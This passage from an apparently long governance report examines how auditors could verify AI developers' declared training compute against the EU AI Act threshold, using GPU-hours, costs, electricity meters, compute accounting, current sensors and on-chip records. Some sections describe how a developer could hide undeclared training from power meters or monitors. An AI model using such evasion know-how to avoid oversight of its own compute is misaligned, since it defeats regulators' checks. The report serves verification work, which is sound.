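| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 7.0 million | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.51 million | 1.46 million | 2.9 |
| Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 4.7 million | About 6 million | 1.27 |
| Two small runs on H200s, 2026 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 87 | 316 | 3.6 |
| Eight small runs on B200s, 2026 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 4,393 | 2,240 | 0.51 |

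The Llama rows are the most worrying because the ratio ranges from 1.16 to 2.9, even though one developer trained all three models on the same type of chip and reported them in the same document. The model card doesn't explain why. An auditor who applied the rule to the 7.0 million hours for the 70B model would infer 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is almost exactly the EU threshold, although the model's size and data imply 6.3 × 10^24.

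The H200 runs have a high ratio, probably because very small models can't keep a large chip busy. Utilisation in these runs works out at 11%. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows the same effect on A100s. Its 410-million-parameter model has 29 times as many parameters as its 14-million-parameter model but took only 8.5 times as many hours. This hardly matters for the law, because nobody passes 10^25 FLOP with a model that small, but it means that an authority can't test its standard on small models and then apply the result to large ones.

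The B200 row shows what happens when the auditor has the wrong chip. If a B200 performs 2.25 times as much arithmetic per hour as an H200, as in the earlier example, the expected hours fall to about 1,950 and the ratio becomes 1.15, close to those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. (This assumes that the reported hours cover all eight runs.)

### Formats, context and idle time

DeepSeek's good result depends on a questionable choice of peak performance. DeepSeek trained the model mostly in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak. If the auditor uses the 8-bit peak, the rule predicts 1.15 million hours and the ratio doubles to 2.4. The auditor would then suspect DeepSeek of performing 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek kept some calculations in more precise formats, so neither peak is quite right, but the choice between them changes the answer more than any other uncertainty about this run.

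Context length, the amount of text a model processes at once, can have an even larger effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that a model with 259 million parameters took 27.9 GPU-hours to train with a context of 512 tokens and 83.4 with a context of 32,000. The formula 6 × P × D does not include context length, and some of the additional hours go into real arithmetic that it omits. An auditor who knew only the number of parameters and tokens could therefore mistake an honest developer's long-context training for an undeclared run.

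When the model, data and chip stay the same, hours are much more predictable. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* retrained three sizes of Pythia, an older family of open models, and needed 4% to 11% more A100-hours than the original developers reported. An auditor who can find someone else's run of a closely matching model may therefore estimate hours better from that run than from a standard utilisation.

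Reports also differ in which hours they count. The 6 million GPU hours reported for Apertus exclude failures, downtime, model loading and slow running early in the project. The report gives a speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU hours, so the reported total covers little more than the time when training was going well. The report also estimates that a team with a working setup could realistically train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU hours, 1.87 times the rule's prediction.

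If an honest developer rented chips to repeat the Apertus run, the cloud company would bill it for all 8.8 million hours. At the rule's 40% utilisation, those hours correspond to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would appear to have exceeded the EU threshold by a quarter, although its actual total would be a third below it.

For the four runs above 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.29, and their spread corresponds to a one-sigma factor of about 1.15, slightly better than the factor of 1.2 for utilisation in the earlier illustration. The mean is more of a problem than the spread. The developer just above the EU threshold in the earlier example raises its ratio by a factor of 1.22, while DeepSeek has a ratio of 1.21 with no sign of a false declaration. An authority could correct the mean by assuming 31% utilisation instead of 40%, but this would be circular because it would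 rely on four totals that developers calculated themselves.

### Why the price remains untested

None of these comparisons tests the assumed price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a training cost of $5.576 million, but DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2. The rule's expected cost is 2.31 million hours at the same price, or $4.61 million. The ratio of the two costs is 1.21, the same as the ratio of the hours, and it would be 1.21 at any shared price. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model card gives no cost. The reported hours would cost $61.7 million at $2 an hour, but the card doesn't show whether Meta spent that much.

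Some published costs are even more circular. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) calculates FLOP from 6 × P × D, converts them to hours at an assumed 400 trillion operations per second, and prices the hours at $2. It doesn't report running times because they varied with conditions on the cluster. Its assumptions are almost identical to the rule's, since 400 trillion is 40.4% of an H100's peak. An auditor who tested such a figure would therefore find near-perfect agreement, which would be worthless as evidence. The published totals are also inconsistent with each other. Around 3,000 hours at $2 cost $6,000, but the paper puts the cost at around $10,000.

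Reported hours can also be calculated from the token count rather than measured separately. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying this by the 14.8 trillion tokens used gives exactly 2.664 million, the reported pretraining total. A total from the cluster's logs would be unlikely to match so exactly, so DeepSeek may have measured the GPU-hours per token and multiplied by the number of tokens. If it did, the hours would exclude any time lost to stoppages, as they do for Apertus, though the report describes training as remarkably stable, with no return to an earlier saved version.

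Meta's reported carbon emissions don't confirm its GPU-hours either. For each of the three Llama models, the emissions on the model card come to about 0.29 kilograms of carbon dioxide per GPU-hour. Meta evidently calculated them from the hours and the chips' maximum power, so if the hours were false, the emissions would be false by the same proportion.

Comparisons between models often mix measured and calculated hours. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget language model, compares the model's training cost with those of other small models. It uses measured training time for its own model but calculates the hours for the MobileLLM models from two phases of "4–5" days and two of "1–2" days. These ranges give anything from 30,720 to 43,008 accelerator-hours. Because the durations are rounded, the upper figure is 40% above the lower one, a larger difference than an auditor would need to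 find near the threshold.

Better disclosure would help only if it were precise. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers publish about pretraining, has separate criteria for the compute, duration, hardware and cloud provider of the final run. These require hardware hours to one significant figure, so a developer that used 1.4 million hours could comply by reporting 1 million. That precision is sensible for comparing how open companies are, but an auditor needs at least one more digit.

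### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The $5.576 million became famous as the price of building a leading AI model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, against 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, as a sign of what better algorithms can achieve, and notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

DeepSeek's reported hours are not suspiciously low for the model it describes. By the formula, Llama took 11.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and it took 11.1 times as many hours. DeepSeek needed fewer hours mainly because its model uses 37 billion parameters per token, compared with Llama's 405 billion, and so requires less arithmetic. Its chips did the arithmetic no faster than Meta's.

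This answers only one of the possible doubts. DeepSeek supplied the number of tokens as well as the hours. If it had trained on twice as many tokens for twice as many hours and halved both figures in the report, the ratio would be the same. Outsiders can count the parameters in the released model, but they can't count the training tokens that way.

A different objection is that the figure covers too little to be the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek acknowledges that the total includes only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out the training of the teacher model R1, an omission that Casper and colleagues criticised. DeepSeek's table lists the whole post-training stage as 5,000 hours, or $10,000, which is plausible only because much of the work had already been done in training R1.

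The hardware cost far more than the run. DeepSeek trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At $42,000 per chip, the price used earlier for an H100 and its share of the server, network and storage, such a cluster would cost about $86 million, 15 times the published training cost. DeepSeek may have paid a different price, and this estimate excludes any other chips the company owned. Meta trained Llama on up to 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000. At the same price, the whole cluster would cost about $1 billion, 16 times the rental value of the run.

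Research adds another large cost. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of its research and development compute as the final runs at Z.ai or MiniMax, between 12% and 23%, all of that compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. This excludes salaries. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost, including equity.

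The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent the compute for the final run, but a very poor one of what DeepSeek spent. People who called the figure misleading and people who defended it were often talking about these different costs. An auditor would face the same difficulty when trying to find a $5.6 million run in a ledger that shows perhaps $86 million of hardware and $45 million of research compute. Those two amounts partly overlap, since research also uses the hardware.

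### Looking for real accounts

A full test of the method needs records of a run's FLOP, accelerator-hours and cost, none of them derived from the others. No published run found so far has all three.

Apertus comes closest to supplying the technical data the method needs. Its report gives the compute, the speed and the approximate hours, and explains what the hours omit. But the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provided the computing as a grant, and the report contains no bill. The report's electricity figure of 5 gigawatt-hours can't replace a bill, because the report calculates it from 90 days of use at an assumed 560 watts per chip module.

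Some small projects disclose more about their costs. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, counts cloud credits as a cost because they could have paid for other work. This is right for an audit, but the stated cost excludes two machines that the developers already owned and used for the project, the electricity for those machines, and the developers' time. An auditor couldn't match the stated cost to a single run without separating the rented hours from the rest.

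*Puro-2B* reports 22,514 measured GPU-hours on consumer RTX 5090 graphics cards over two phases. According to its title, training cost no more than $5,090. If that covers both phases, the price was at most 23 cents per GPU-hour. At the rule's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the same hours would cost about $45,000, almost nine times the budget. The $5,090 is a spending limit, not a recorded expense, and may itself have been calculated by multiplying the hours by a rate.

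The listed companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on research and development compute, but Denain and Wu had to assume rates to price the companies' final training runs.

The method has therefore not been validated against real accounts. The published runs support an effective utilisation of roughly 25% to 35% for large models on H100-class chips, but provide no evidence about the price, the uplift or how a company divides its spending between runs. Those three accounted for most of the error in the earlier illustration.

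A supercomputing centre could probably run the first proper test. Its scheduling software records which job used which chips and for how long, its accounts contain the purchase and electricity costs, and researchers on open projects can supply token logs. This would test the calculation for owned clusters, and academic projects with cloud invoices could test it for rented chips.

Neither test would need many runs. With n independent runs, the relative uncertainty in the measured spread is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), if the errors are roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. That is 41% for the four large runs above, and it would be about 20% for 14 runs. To measure how often the check catches a false declaration, the researchers could halve the declared compute for some of the runs and give the files to auditors who don't know which ones they changed.

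## Following up a discrepancy with other evidence

When a ledger cost falls outside the tolerance, the auditor should begin with the documents that are easiest to get, such as contracts and job logs, and approach suppliers or inspect a data centre only if a gap remains. Each document replaces an assumption behind the expected cost, so the tolerance narrows, and the auditor can stop once the remaining gap fits within it.

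Suppose a developer declares 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, for a run on rented H100s. At the standard price of $2 an hour, with 40% utilisation and a 25% uplift, the auditor expects about 7.0 million accelerator-hours and a cost of $17.4 million. The ledger shows $56 million, which is 3.2 times as much and above the illustrative limit of 2.8. (The developer and its figures are invented.)

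### From dollars to hours

The auditor first asks for the rental contract. It sets a price of $3.20 an hour that includes the network, storage and electricity, so the auditor can drop the uplift. At that price the declared run should have cost about $22 million, and the ledger total is 2.5 times that. The high price explains part of the gap. But the contract also removes almost all the error in price and overheads, which lowers the limit from 2.8 to about 1.9, so the ratio of 2.5 is still too high. If the contract price had been $4.50, the ledger total would have been only 1.8 times the expected cost, and the auditor could have stopped.

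The auditor next obtains the number of chip-hours. At $3.20 per chip-hour, $56 million buys 17.5 million, which matches the cloud company's billing records. The developer's job logs show 8.5 million chip-hours for the declared run and 5.0 million for experiments and serving customers. The developer says it reserved the remaining 4.0 million but left the chips idle.

The declared run took 8.5 million hours instead of 7.0 million, which implies an effective utilisation of 33%. That is ordinary for a large run, so inefficiency and stoppages plausibly explain the extra 1.5 million hours. The EU's definition lets the developer exclude experiments that only informed its engineers, and compute used to serve customers is excluded because it isn't training. The auditor should still ask for evidence about the largest jobs in these two categories, because the developer labelled them itself.

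The main problem is the 4.0 million idle hours, which are enough for 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation. If the developer used them to train the same model, the model's true total is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The auditor needs the same documents when the ledger is far below the expected cost. The chips may be fully depreciated, the developer may have paid with cloud credits, or a parent company may have paid part of the bill. The auditor still has to find the missing spending, because accounts that omit part of the cost of a declared run could also omit an undeclared run.

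### Two estimates of the same run

The declared run may itself have been larger than the developer says. To test this, Erben and colleagues propose comparing the hardware-based estimate with the architecture-based one. In the example, the developer reports a model with 110 billion parameters (P) trained on 15 trillion tokens (D). The formula 6 × P × D gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, exactly the declared total.

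The auditor calculates the hardware-based estimate by multiplying the 8.5 million hours by the chips' peak performance and their utilisation. But developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second. If this developer did so over the same 8.5 million hours, the hours cancel out and the two estimates must agree, even if the declared figures are wrong. The comparison is informative only if the utilisation figure comes from another source.

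A short re-run of the training program could show what utilisation it reaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's AI projects, suggests repeating portions of a declared program and counting the operations. Suppose a re-run on the same type of chip reaches 42% utilisation. The 8.5 million hours would then be enough for 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 28% more than the developer declared and above the EU threshold. At 42%, the declared run needs only 6.6 million working hours, so the developer would have to show that failures and restarts took up the other 1.9 million, which the cluster's failure logs should confirm or rule out.

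The comparison is coarse without such detail. Erben and colleagues consider a twofold gap normal and treat a tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. For gaps in between, it is sensible to ask the developer to justify each estimate and disclose its inputs, as they also suggest.

This method would not detect fraudulent reporting, since a developer could supply false inputs that agree with each other. To check the inputs directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. Adding more kinds of estimate helps somewhat, since a dishonest developer then has to keep more figures consistent.

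Erben and colleagues describe a way to estimate training compute without the developer's records. An authority could test a released model and use scaling laws to infer its training compute from its performance. They suggest this for spot checks on models that developers have declared to be well below the threshold. It would be poor evidence against a particular company, however, because a developer with unusually efficient algorithms would appear to have under-reported its compute.

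### The electricity bill

The auditor can use energy consumption as a physical measure of the cluster's activity. The reference run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million accelerator-hours. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the power for the server and the building's cooling, the run uses 9.8 gigawatt-hours.

The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption based on the server in the earlier ownership example. That server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 for each of its eight chips, and the 14% allowance for cooling and power distribution raises this to 1.45. Servers often draw less than their rated power. At the 75% assumed in that example, each chip would need 1.09 kilowatts and the run would use 7.7 gigawatt-hours. A reasonable range for an honestly declared run is therefore about 7.7 to 10.2 gigawatt-hours, before allowing for differences in utilisation.

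The energy reading has to come from a meter, because an estimate calculated from running time, like the one for Apertus, can't confirm the declared hours. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, but it accepts either a known or an estimated figure.

In the example, an electricity meter could test the claim that the chips stood idle for 4.0 million hours. Suppose a chip and its share of the building draw 1.4 kilowatts when the chip is busy and 0.4 when it is idle. The whole 17.5 million hours would then have used 20.5 gigawatt-hours if the claim is true, and 24.5 if the chips were busy throughout. An annual total can't separate these cases, because chips that were busy throughout but drew 1.09 kilowatts would have used only 19.1 gigawatt-hours.

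Monthly electricity readings are much better because the auditor can compare the cluster's use in different months. If the developer says that the chips were idle in March and April, electricity use in those months should be about 70% lower than during the main run. If it isn't, the auditor can reject the explanation without knowing exactly how much power a busy chip draws. This wouldn't prove that the chips were used for training, because they might have been serving customers.

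Electricity readings are harder to interpret when a developer is trying to disguise how much computation it did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that an NVIDIA A100 used for each arithmetic operation. Within a single 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 trillionths of a joule, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. Across all the formats they tested, it varied about 25-fold. The same electricity use is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computation.

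They then calculated how much undeclared work a power reading could not rule out, as a fraction of the most the machine could do in the declared format over the same period. The upper bound was 1.16, which can exceed one because the undeclared work might use a faster format. This bound combines several worst cases that may not be possible at once, but a schedule they designed to hide work from the meter concealed at least 0.41. When they assumed that the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059.

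The 4,000 H100s in the earlier example of an owned cluster could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at peak. If the results for one A100 applied to that cluster, a developer could conceal 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, from an auditor who had only a power meter. Under the strictest conditions, the figure would be 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An energy check therefore works well for exposing an honest mistake or a careless lie about idle chips, but a determined developer could defeat it unless the auditor can also re-run the declared work.

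### Accounting for the whole cluster

The methods so far mostly start from one training run and check whether the evidence fits it. The treaty procedure described earlier, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, starts from the cluster and compares its declared and verified uses with its total capacity. It also suits audits of owned clusters.

Counting chip-hours deals with the allocation problem that costs leave open. In the cluster of 4,000 chips, four defensible ways of dividing the cost put the price of one training run between $12.0 million and $22.6 million, but the run used 7.0 million chip-hours under all four. Accountants can argue over which project should pay for an idle chip, but they have no reason to disagree about whether it was idle. The total number of hours is also fixed, because 4,000 chips provide 35.0 million chip-hours a year and an inspector can count the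 chips. A developer that removes hours from a training run therefore has to record them under another entry and produce evidence for that entry.

The developer in that example recorded 10.5 million idle hours. The auditor could verify them using electricity meters on each server's power supply, as Baker and colleagues suggest, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters.

Verifying the hours in use requires more access. The developer could save copies of a model during training, along with the data and settings, so that inspectors can repeat short segments and compare the results. This requires a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could instead read the developer's code, which needs no new technology but exposes some of its most valuable information.

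The auditor doesn't have to explain every hour. An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take 7.0 million hours, or 20% of this cluster's year. At 60%, the top of the usual range, it would take 4.7 million, or 13%. If the developer can verify 90% of its hours, the remaining 10% is too small for either run in a 16-bit format. With 40,000 chips, the unexplained share would have to be below 1.3%, and with 400,000 chips below 0.13%. Compute accounting is therefore much harder at the companies with the most compute, unless the thresholds rise as their clusters grow.

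Counting operations instead of hours brings back the problem of repeated calculations. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A dishonest operator could use the extra operations for other work and attribute them to recalculation.

Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than expected. But if the verifier assumes 60% and an honest developer achieves 35%, about 42% of the cluster's expected output will seem to be missing. They suggest assuming a value that operators can achieve in practice, and giving technical help to those that fall short. An auditor who counts hours avoids this false alarm, but has to accept that the declared job needed all the hours in its entry.

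### Sensors and records from the chips

A sensor could help check the register's weakest line, the one for serving customers, where a developer could disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor outside the chip could distinguish training from serving. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a small language model or running one.

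Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the current during permitted work. The model divides the current into five-second windows and flags any that look unlike those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training he had deliberately disguised. When run continuously, it also detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

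The main weakness is the reference. If it lacks a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the inspectors know that something is wrong. If the operator secretly includes training in the reference, the monitor can later miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly check that the monitor still reacts to known training.

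An alarm also shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing would set it off, and the sensor doesn't count FLOP. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about a cluster of thousands of chips. The evidence for whole data centres is weaker still. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its detection methods on artificial power data because real data were not available.

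Chips could also keep the records themselves. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes its work. Many such devices could together certify that a model's training used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total or the developer's code. An auditor could then check the declared compute without relying on a price or an assumed utilisation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that such devices would take two to five years to develop.

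An auditor usually sees a discrepancy in the ledger months after the training run, so sensors and chip records can help only if they were in place at the time. The auditor can still use invoices, job logs and electricity bills, which exist anyway.

### Employees

Employees can also give evidence about past runs, including runs on a cluster the developer never disclosed. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues note that the authority could still decide whether AI developers' staff need additional protection. They would extend such protection to cloud companies' staff.

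Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. An employee may know a fact that contradicts the declaration without knowing that the declaration is false. An engineer might remember how long the main run lasted, for example, and the person who schedules jobs would know whether the cluster was really idle in March. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare the parts of a declaration that concern their own work with what they know. This could fail if the developer tells very few people about the hidden run and those people stay loyal.

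### The methods compared

The table assumes that the developer has declared at least one run. "Undeclared run" means a separate run that it left out.

| Method | What it measures | Precision | Access needed | Readiness | Can it reveal an undeclared run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract prices and billed hours | Chip-hours bought | Good for hours, but up to threefold uncertainty in FLOP | Contracts and suppliers' records | Records already exist | Yes, if hours remain unexplained |
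| Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates | Consistency of a declared total | Honest estimates can differ twofold | Developer's technical documents | Usable now | No |
| Electricity readings | Energy used by the cluster | Roughly 25% for hours, much worse for FLOP if the developer is deceptive | Meter readings, preferably monthly or finer | Usable now where meters exist | Sometimes, if the developer claims that the chips were idle |
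| Compute accounting | Uses of all known chips | Depends on the share of hours verified | Job register, inspections and perhaps code | Registers are possible now, but secure re-running needs development | Yes, on a known cluster |
| Supply-current sensors | Whether a chip is doing declared work | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged in one experiment | Sensors and witnessed reference recordings | Tested on one chip | Yes, while the sensors are in place |
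| On-chip records | Work done by each chip | Potentially high | New or modified hardware | Proposal | Yes, on chips with the device |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Unpredictable | Legal protection and a safe way to report | Existing EU law | Yes, even on an undisclosed cluster |

In the example, monthly readings may show that chips were busy during the supposedly idle hours, and the developer may be unable or unwilling to say what they were doing. That wouldn't prove that it trained the declared model for longer. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, and add that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. A law on training compute could do the same by requiring developers to keep job records and penalising those that fail to produce them. The authority could then act on the 4.0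 million missing hours without proving how many FLOP the chips performed in them.
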